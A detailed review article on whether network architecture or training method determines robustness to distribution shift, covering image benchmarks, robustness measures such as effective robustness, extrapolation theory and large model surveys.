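# Does neural architecture, rather than training method, determine robustness to distribution shift?

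## What the question asks and how robustness is measured

A neural network learns from a set of examples, and engineers usually test it on new examples from the same source. Its accuracy on these is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In use, the network often receives data that differ from its training data, such as photographs from another country, tissue slides from another hospital, or questions longer than any in its training set. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call accuracy on data from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They call a network robust to the extent that its accuracy does not drop under such a shift.

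A network's accuracy on ordinary images can differ widely from its accuracy on distorted ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested a large vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through self-attention. The network sorted ordinary photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 24.6% when the researchers pasted small pieces of other photographs over the pictures, and to 45.2% when they rebuilt the pictures as mosaics of other images. Random guessing would score about 6%. The researchers then trained the network further on some 336,000 pictures with the benchmark's distortions, changing its weights but not its structure, and the two scores rose to 67.4% and 80.6%.

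After the extra training, the distortions were no longer unfamiliar to the network, so that result does not settle the matter in favour of training. Li and colleagues ran the experiment to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to recognise the object. People also found them hard, scoring an average of 29.1% on the pasted pictures and 50.8% on the mosaics. It is still unclear how much of such a loss, and of the differences between models, comes from a network's structure and how much from its training.

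### Architecture and training method

Architecture means the structure of a network that is fixed before training: the type of layer, the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each (width), the connections between them and the total number of parameters (adjustable values). The type of layer affects what a network learns easily. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each layer slides small learned filters across the image, so a unit responds only to neighbouring pixels, and the same pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (Gojić, Vincan and colleagues, 2023) counts both properties as inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. A vision transformer (ViT) has no built-in restriction to neighbouring pixels, since self-attention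 connects every image patch with every other.

Training method means everything other than architecture that shapes the weights. Training repeats a cycle in which the network makes predictions, a loss function scores the errors, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The method consists of the data, the objective (the quantity that training minimises) and the training recipe. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The recipe covers the optimiser, schedule, length of training, augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples) and regularisation (constraints that discourage memorising). Many networks are pre-trained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a particular task.

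Pre-training data should be considered separately from objective and recipe because the data can determine whether a test is out-of-distribution at all. Blurred photographs were unfamiliar to a network trained on the curated pictures of the 2010s, but they are common on the web. Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images in LAION, a web collection used to train many current models. If a ViT pre-trained on LAION beats an older CNN on blurred pictures, the score alone does not show whether the lead comes from self-attention or from the blurred pictures the ViT has already seen.

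*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of camera-based driving, measured the mean success rate of different policy networks under unfamiliar conditions. With an image-processing stage that used no large pre-trained model, the rate was 36.9% for a fully connected network, 40.4% for a CNN and 57.2% for a ViT. When large pre-trained models supplied the ViT's input features, its rate rose to between 84.0% and 88.5%. The best ViT scored 48 points above the plain CNN, but the change of policy network accounts for only about 17 of those points. The other 31 cannot be credited to data alone, because the pre-trained models have their own architectures.

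Differences in training recipe can also mislead when architecture and data are equal. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared two ways of passing on what a pre-trained ViT had learned to new copies of the same architecture. Some copies started from the old network's weights, while others started from random weights and were trained to reproduce its attention maps, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. The copies trained on attention maps looked less robust, but an early-stopping rule had cut their training short. When Ponnock let them finish the full schedule, the gap fell below a preset threshold in two of three repetitions, so much of the apparent effect of the objective was due to training length.

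### Kinds of shift

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if it is made by modifying existing images, for instance by adding noise or blur. Such shifts still lower the accuracy of current models. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur that imitates frosted glass lowers accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by 9.4% for a model that was not trained on the task's labels.

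A natural shift uses unmodified images from a different source. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020) trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. The error rate roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, whichever augmentation the networks were trained with.

Other shifts break a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a network can tell them apart by the background and then fail on a sea turtle on land. Such failures barely lower average accuracy when sea turtles on land are rare in the test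 data, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst (here, perhaps, sea turtles on land).

Finally, an input may consist of familiar parts but be longer than any training example or combine them in a new way. For example, a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits may be given twenty-digit numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes tests that give models that handle both images and text new combinations of familiar attributes and relations. Such tests mostly check whether a network has learned the underlying rule.

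These categories describe how a shift comes about. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, instead measure what has changed in the data, and they do so along two dimensions. Diversity shift means that new inputs appear: features turn up in the test data that never occurred in training, or the reverse. Correlation shift means that the features are familiar but their link with the label has changed. Both measures concern only features that do not themselves fix the correct label, such as background or colour. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test data, z for a feature and y for a label. For features with separate values, the definitions come to:

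diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over features that occur in only one of the two data sets

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|, with the outer sum over features that occur in both and the inner sum over labels

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. Colored MNIST, a test made of handwritten digits in red or green, can illustrate them with invented numbers. Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both the training and test data. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones carry label 1, and in the test the two percentages swap. No new colour appears, so diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the square root is ½ and the differences in the two label probabilities add up to 1.6, so their product is 0.8. Correlation shift is half the sum of the two colours' products, or ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If every test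 digit were blue instead, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift 0.

Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for existing data sets and found that most had mainly one kind of shift. Most of the specialised training algorithms they tried beat ERM on no more than one kind. A robustness result from a single data set may therefore hold for only one kind of shift.

### The image test sets

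Most of the image experiments use ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, and a handful of shifted test sets built around it.

- For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity.
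- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, misclassifies.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each class.
- For Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes surface texture useless as a clue.
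- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs that its makers collected by ImageNet's original procedure.

Comparisons of architectures on ImageNet-A need care because its creators chose images that one architecture, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbs steeply for models above that level. ImageNet-R again raises the problem of pre-training data. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, but Instagram has many, so Hendrycks and colleagues gave little weight to the gains of a model pre-trained on a billion Instagram images.

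### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Another is the accuracy drop, which is in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus OOD accuracy. The two can rank models in opposite orders. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% ID to 75% OOD, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy but also the larger drop, 14 points compared with 5.

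The drop can also shrink even as accuracy falls on both ordinary and shifted images. On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's accuracy at 92.1% on ordinary photographs and 36.1% on renditions, a drop of 56 points. Adversarial training, which feeds the network images altered to fool it, cut the drop to 43.5 points but lowered accuracy to 74.9% on ordinary photographs and 31.4% on renditions.

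For ImageNet-C the usual summary is mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN. The division stops hard corruptions such as fog from outweighing mild ones such as brightness. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, in percent:

corruption error of f = (sum of f's error rates over the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same severities)

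AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and ResNet-50's is 76.7. But ResNet-50 also has a lower error rate on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error rate before the division. They found negligible change in this measure from AlexNet to the ResNets. The ResNets were more accurate on both clean and corrupted photographs, but corruption raised their error rates by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

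Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, corrects for ID accuracy by comparison with other models. ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together along a regular trend, so one can fit that trend to a set of baseline models and see how far a given model f lies above it:

effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. Suppose baseline models with 76% ID accuracy score 64% on the shifted test. A model with 76% ID and 70% OOD accuracy then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

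The trend is usually a straight line when accuracies are plotted on a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1 − x)), and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines the baseline as logit β(x) = w·logit(x) + b, where w and b are fitted by linear regression. The scale stretches the ends of the range. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the closely related probit scale and reports that the trends are much more precise on either scale than on raw percentages. If w is 1 in the invented example, the baseline for a model with 86% ID accuracy is 77.5%.

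Effective robustness is measured against a single in-distribution (ID) test set, which can mislead when models were pre-trained on different data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally appeared to have greater effective robustness when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models did when the ID test was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked robust when the ID test did not match its training data, because a lower ID accuracy reduces the accuracy that β predicts under shift. Shi and colleagues therefore fit β to both ID accuracies at once. When they did the same for CIFAR-10.2, a shifted version of a ten-class set of small images, the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6.

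Some authors use the name for a different quantity. Ponnock divides OOD accuracy by ID accuracy, and the two definitions can disagree. On the invented trend, a model with 86% ID and 75% OOD accuracy has a ratio of 87%, compared with 84% for baseline models with 76% ID accuracy, yet it lies 2.5 points below the trend. The definitions also disagreed in Ponnock's own runs, where the ratio rose with longer training while OOD accuracy fell relative to the trend.

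### Three readings of "determine"

Whether architecture determines robustness depends on which outcome is measured. The simplest is raw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the question is then which factor affects it most. This is the outcome that matters to someone choosing a model to deploy, who has no reason to care whether a gain also appears on in-distribution data.

A stricter reading compares models at equal ID accuracy, so it corresponds to effective robustness. It excludes any benefit an architecture brings by making the network better at the task in general. Architecture could therefore have no effect on effective robustness and still have a large effect on raw OOD accuracy.

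The remaining reading concerns which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. "Has flippers" and "is surrounded by water" may both fit a set of turtle photographs, and accuracy on similar photographs doesn't show which one the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues tested this kind of choice with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet named one of the two objects, it chose the one that matched the shape 22% of the time. The same architecture trained on Stylized-ImageNet did so 81% of the time. Four CNN architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet ranged from 17% to 43%, so changing the training data affected the use of shape more than switching among those four architectures did.

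Two imaginary models show how the readings can differ. Both start from a CNN that lies on the invented trend, with 76% ID and 64% OOD accuracy. Model A replaces the CNN with a ViT and keeps the same data, objective and training recipe. Model B keeps the CNN and trains it on more varied photographs. The last column gives the share of pictures of sea turtles on land that each model labels "tortoise" because of the background.

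| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Effective robustness | Misled by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting CNN | 76% | 64% | 0 | 80% |
| A: new architecture | 84% | 75% | 0.3 points | 79% |
| B: new data | 78% | 72% | 5.4 points | 80% |

Changing the architecture raised raw OOD accuracy by 11 points and adding data raised it by 8, so the architecture matters more by that measure. When models are compared at equal ID accuracy, almost all of the architecture's gain disappears, and the data matter more. Neither change made any real difference to the rule, because the added photographs still showed sea turtles in water. If the turtles in the shifted test set are swimming too, its scores will not reveal the problem.

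## What theory predicts about architecture outside the training distribution

Several rules can fit the same training photographs, as the turtle example showed. If the training data include inputs like those in the shifted test set, enough data will eliminate the wrong rules whatever the architecture. Otherwise, the result depends on which of the remaining rules the learning system tends to select.

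### When the training data settle the answer

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a guarantee for the favourable case. They assume that one function gives the correct label for training and test inputs alike, and that the network can represent it. A number r measures the overlap between the two distributions. For every set of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the test data, one divides its probability in training by its probability in the test, and r is the smallest of these ratios. Suppose r is above zero and the number of training examples is at least

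C · V ÷ (ε·r) · log(1 ÷ (δ·ε·r))

where C is a constant and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the network's possible functions can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the training examples perfectly has an error rate of at most ε on the test data.

If inputs common in the test are at worst a fifth as common in training, r is 0.2, and the network needs a little over five times as many examples as it would without a shift. Architecture enters the formula only through V, which is larger for more flexible networks, so they need more examples. The optimiser does not appear in the formula because the theorem holds for any function that fits the examples. Aaronson and colleagues point out that V is usually far too large in modern networks for such formulas to explain their success. The theorem describes what ample data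 would achieve, and in practice one architecture may still learn the right function from fewer examples than another.

### When several functions remain

The guarantee fails when r is zero, which happens whenever a sizeable part of the test data never occurred in training. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One function that fits these photographs always names the animal correctly. Another names it correctly when the pixel is red but names the other animal when the pixel is yellow. Because both functions fit every photograph with a red pixel, training on more of them cannot distinguish between the two.

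A preference for simple functions would exclude the second rule, but what counts as simple depends on how the network represents functions. One could design a network in which the reversing rule is simpler. The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen before that date supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally.

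Aaronson and colleagues show that if the true function and the learned one each use at most k of n features, only the features used by either function need to keep the same distribution between training and test data. The number of examples needed then grows roughly with V + k·log n. A network that ignores an irrelevant pixel is therefore safe however that pixel changes. But the condition also covers irrelevant features that the learned function uses, so a network that has learned to use the pixel is not protected. Ordinary training does not force a network to use few features.

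The same problem arises with functions of a single number. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with 4ˣ⁻¹. The curves meet at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The paper also proves a limit on telling such curves apart from n noisy observations inside the range. No procedure can guarantee a probability above Φ(t/2) of identifying the true curve, whichever of the two it is. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t = √n·ε/σ, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the curves inside the range and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

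With 100 observations, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance. With a million observations, it is almost 100%, so the limit restricts learning only when the noise is large for the amount of data. If the functions agree exactly inside the range, as with the red pixel, ε is 0 and the limit is 50% regardless of the number of observations.

Cross-validation, which tests models on held-out training data, can choose a poor model even when noise is not the problem. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a sine curve using four representations of the input, including one made of sines and cosines and two made of polynomials. Cross-validation picked the sines and cosines in 81.3% of 300 trials, while scoring the representations on points just beyond the training range picked them in every trial. A little data from outside the training range may therefore help more than choosing a model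 more cleverly with data from inside it.

Whether an input lies outside the training range is less obvious for a photograph than for a single number. For photographs, it makes more sense to judge the range by the features a network uses than by pixels. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites work showing that, when inputs have many dimensions, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the region that the training points enclose. Judged by its pixels, nearly every new photograph would therefore be an extrapolation, yet networks classify new photographs from a familiar source well.

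With strong assumptions about the function, the training data can also determine its values outside the training range. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates outside that range for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on an interval determine them everywhere. For example, exact observations of x² between −1 and 1 determine its value at 10. This helps a network only if its bias favours such functions, and the paper's estimators need an estimate of how far the test data extend beyond the training range.

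### What chooses among the functions that fit

Architecture is only one source of the preference. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining the class of functions and the optimiser as selecting one within it. The random starting weights matter too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about the same ID accuracy. They repeated training for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on ID data but differed on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. The architecture was the same each time, so it alone could not have determined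 their behaviour.

The effect is not always large. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of natural distribution shifts, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 points on ID data, excluding two data sets whose OOD scores come from small subgroups. The collection includes training data from several sources and an OOD validation set, which may have limited which functions the models could learn.

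Architecture can nonetheless bias networks consistently toward one kind of solution. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) reports that, under certain conditions, standard vision networks consistently learn complex rules even though a linear one would fit the training and test data perfectly. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares small language models (124 million parameters) that had the same starting weights, data order and settings, and differed only in how many attention heads used a sigmoid function. This difference had little effect on in-distribution text but a sharp, uneven effect on text from other sources, as the underdetermination argument predicts.

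### Straight lines far from the data

The most precise result on a particular architecture comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They studied fully connected networks with ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is made of a finite number of linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any direction from the origin. For two-layer networks, they proved that the difference between the network's slope along that direction and a constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

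Suppose such a network learns y = x² perfectly between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts 1 + 2(x − 1), which gives 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The shortfall is (x − 1)², which is 1 at x = 2 and 81 at x = 10. The theorem does not guarantee a slope of exactly 2, since the slope depends on the training data, but the gap between a parabola and any straight line eventually grows without limit.

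If the target function is linear, however, Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns it everywhere, given plentiful training data that extend in all directions from the origin. They connect this condition to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the data and the guarantee no longer holds. Successful extrapolation therefore requires both a suitable architecture and suitable data.

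The proofs assume squared loss and the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide and is trained in infinitely small steps. No real network is in that regime, but the straight-line behaviour still appeared in experiments with finite networks of various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. A linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in their predictions outside the training range.

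Networks with other components extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolate tanh functions but not others. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones do not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Transformers use layer normalisation, a rescaling step, throughout. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, again for infinitely wide networks, that a single such step keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the data. Such a network cannot follow x² either, because its output flattens out while x² keeps growing.

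These theorems fit numerical tasks better than photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so sketches and blurred pictures do not lie ever farther from the training data in one direction. For images, the theory suggests that architecture affects extrapolation but does not show which architecture should do best.

### Building the right step into the network

Some networks do extrapolate on non-linear tasks. Xu and colleagues explain this by algorithmic alignment, the idea that a network extrapolates well if its fixed structure already contains the task's non-linear steps, so that the learned parts only have to supply linear ones.

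The main example is finding the shortest route through a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each place's distance from the start by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeping the smallest total. A graph neural network similarly updates each node from its neighbours. If the architecture takes the minimum over neighbours, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is linear. If the architecture sums over neighbours, as is more common, the learned part must reproduce the minimum, which is nonlinear, but its approximation becomes linear beyond the training range. In the experiments, both versions did well on graphs like the training ones, but the version with the minimum had much lower errors on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths.

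Xu and colleagues proved this for one simple task, finding the largest number of connections any node in a graph has. The proof assumes identical node features and an infinitely wide network. For other tasks, the claim remains a hypothesis supported by experiments. Extrapolation also depended on the training data. The network that takes a maximum extrapolated worse after training on rings or ladders, where nodes vary too little in their number of connections.

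The non-linear step can also go into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues supplied each pair's mass and distance already combined as in Newton's law. This added no information, but the same network extrapolated better. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical fully connected networks to predict sin x, giving one the value x and the other the values sin x and cos x. Both had errors of 0.3% in the training range, but outside it the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. They also trained a transformer and two state-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state, on a repeating sequence. All three had error rates of at most 0.2% at new positions with a position signal that matched the period, and over 96% with two standard signals, so the type of layer hardly mattered in that task. Whether such a signal counts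 as architecture or data preparation depends partly on how the terms are defined.

A neural network can extrapolate poorly even with a suitable input. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them up to x = 10. The relation between the logarithms of x and y is a straight line, so linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.2%. A fully connected network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

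Built-in structure helps only with the change it was built for. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), networks with exact rotational symmetry learned a quantity that depends only on the distance from a centre. Their error was 0.046 at unseen angles, no worse than at familiar ones, but at unseen distances it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. Similarly, a CNN's shared filters give it an advantage when objects move across the picture, but no obvious protection against a change of texture or background.

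### Size under a shift in the inputs

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses how the number of parameters affects robustness to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Inputs follow a normal distribution, labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow to infinity in fixed proportion.

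Once there are more hidden units than training examples, adding units never increases the error on shifted data, and never widens the gap between shifted and ordinary error if the shift is a hard one. A shift is hard if it moves variation towards directions in which the training inputs varied little. Without regularisation the two errors also follow an exact straight line as the network grows:

shifted error = E₀ + s · ID error

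The constants E₀ and s do not depend on the network's size, and s is at least 1 for hard shifts. Suppose, with invented values, that E₀ = 0.1 and s = 1.5. If a larger network reduces ID error from 0.4 to 0.2, shifted error falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The gap between the two errors narrows from 0.3 to 0.2, which looks like greater robustness, but both networks lie on the same line, so the larger one has no effective robustness relative to the smaller. The theory therefore implies that size improves raw OOD performance but has no effect when ID performance is equal.

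Tripuraneni and colleagues found strongly curved relations when the model had fewer hidden units than training examples, and the error peaks when the two numbers are about equal. The results can also fail when the overall scale of the inputs changes, although normalisation often removes such changes in practice. The larger difference from deep networks is that this model's hidden features are random, whereas a deep network learns its features and can learn a misleading one. The theory also assumes that the training inputs vary in every direction, which rules out a pixel that is always red.

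### Size and learning from a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how far the task may move from the expected distribution before such a model fails. Their bound is

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

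Here ρ is the size of the shift in tasks, d the number of input dimensions, N the number of examples in the prompt, and m the dimension of each attention head, used as the measure of capacity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable shift grows with √m, so four times the capacity would allow twice the shift. That follows from the term containing m, but the next term does not shrink as m grows. With their value of C₂ = ½, that term alone equals the allowed increase in error, ε, once ρ² reaches 2ε√N. For a prompt of fixed length, the guaranteed tolerance therefore levels off as m increases.

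The theorem covers a single attention layer without the usual softmax step, trained to its global optimum on linear tasks with normally distributed weights. At that optimum, the layer performs ridge regression, a standard linear method, on the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the layer's sensitivity to the task, and it does not contain m. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof through what they call "linear multi-head scaling assumptions", so the growth with √m is closer to an assumption than to a discovery about attention. They checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the steps follow from the premises but cannot show that trained networks satisfy those premises.

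The kind of shift also limits what the bound can explain. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a similar layer and finds that it easily tolerates a change of task if the prompts are long enough. The layer cannot fully tolerate a change in the distribution of inputs, which is the kind of shift in most image benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 21 pretrained models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to sort texts into safe and unsafe from a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. The tolerance is the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. These are the results for one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct:

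| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | Tolerance, 4 examples | Tolerance, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 57% | 47% |

Doubling the head dimension should raise the tolerance by about 41%. Between the two smallest models, it rose by 8% with four examples and 16% with eight. The 3-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, although both have the same head dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's extra layers. But in another family, Cerebras-GPT, a model with 24 layers tolerated 20% and one with 12 layers tolerated 30%, also at equal head dimension.

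Across all 21 models, tolerance of wrong labels correlated strongly (0.90) with accuracy on correctly labelled examples, so much of the pattern may reflect general ability. Training made a large difference at the smallest size. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tolerated no wrong labels before instruction tuning and 37% after it, with the same architecture. Tolerances above 50% are also odd for a test of learning from examples, because a model that stays accurate when most labels are wrong is probably relying on what it already knew. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a qualitative stress test, since wrong labels are not the kind of shift their theorem covers.

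### Predictions that experiments can check

The theorems cover simplified networks, but together they lead to several expectations about real ones.

- Architectures with equal ID accuracy should differ little on shifts whose relevant features were well represented in training. Larger differences should appear when those features take new values or combinations. Large gaps between architectures on well-covered shifts would count against the underdetermination argument.
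- An architecture should have an advantage on changes that match its built-in structure and little or none on others. A type of layer that led on every kind of shift at equal ID accuracy would need another explanation.
- Larger networks should have higher OOD accuracy but stay on the same trend as smaller ones. Spurious correlations could break this pattern, and a separate theory about memorised minority examples predicts that size can then do harm.
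- Training data that contain the missing combinations, such as sea turtles on land, should change which rule a network learns even if its architecture stays the same. They should also shrink the differences between architectures.
- Where the data leave the rule open, repeated training runs of one architecture should vary more on shifted data than on ordinary data. A comparison of two architectures then needs several runs of each, because a single pair could differ by chance.
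- On tasks with an exact rule, including tests on longer inputs, success should depend on whether the network or its input representation contains the right non-linear step. Extra parameters alone should not supply it.

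## Surveys of existing models: accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Researchers can check these expectations by testing many existing networks at once. They plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, fit a trend to the ordinary models and look for models well above it, which have effective robustness. If architecture had a large effect on effective robustness, CNNs and ViTs would tend to form separate lines, whereas they would share a line if it had no effect.

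### One line for many architectures

Taori and colleagues ran the first large survey of this kind in 2020, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard ImageNet training, ranging from AlexNet to the much later EfficientNet. Another 86 had some feature meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, special augmentation or a modified architecture, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet.

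On the four test sets with newly gathered images, in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy well. The share of the variation that a linear fit accounted for (r²) was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Architectures differed in accuracy, but Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture did not make a model substantially more robust than its ID accuracy predicted.

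Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the line were trained on extra data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several CNNs trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But extra data did not always help: a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

A model above the line can still be less accurate on shifted data than a model trained normally. On one test, which scores a model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training. Effective robustness on artificially corrupted images also had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness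 on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, so an architecture's lead on ImageNet-C may not carry over to natural shifts.

A year later Miller and colleagues extended the method to more than 3,000 models and to tasks beyond ImageNet. In the main comparisons, all models for a task learned from the same training set, while architecture and training recipe varied. These are some of their fits on the probit scale:

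| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

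Miller and colleagues called the pattern "accuracy on the line". It held even for methods that are not deep networks, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training set. On CIFAR-10.2, changing the model size, regularisation or optimiser moved models along the line but not off it. Stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training images had the same effect.

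### Why different models might share a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on how well its own direction lines up with the line between the centres. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so the random movement hardly affects any of the classifiers. What remains is

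probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The slope α/γ describes the shift and is the same for every classifier. If it is 0.7, a model with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and a model with 95% should have about 87.5%.

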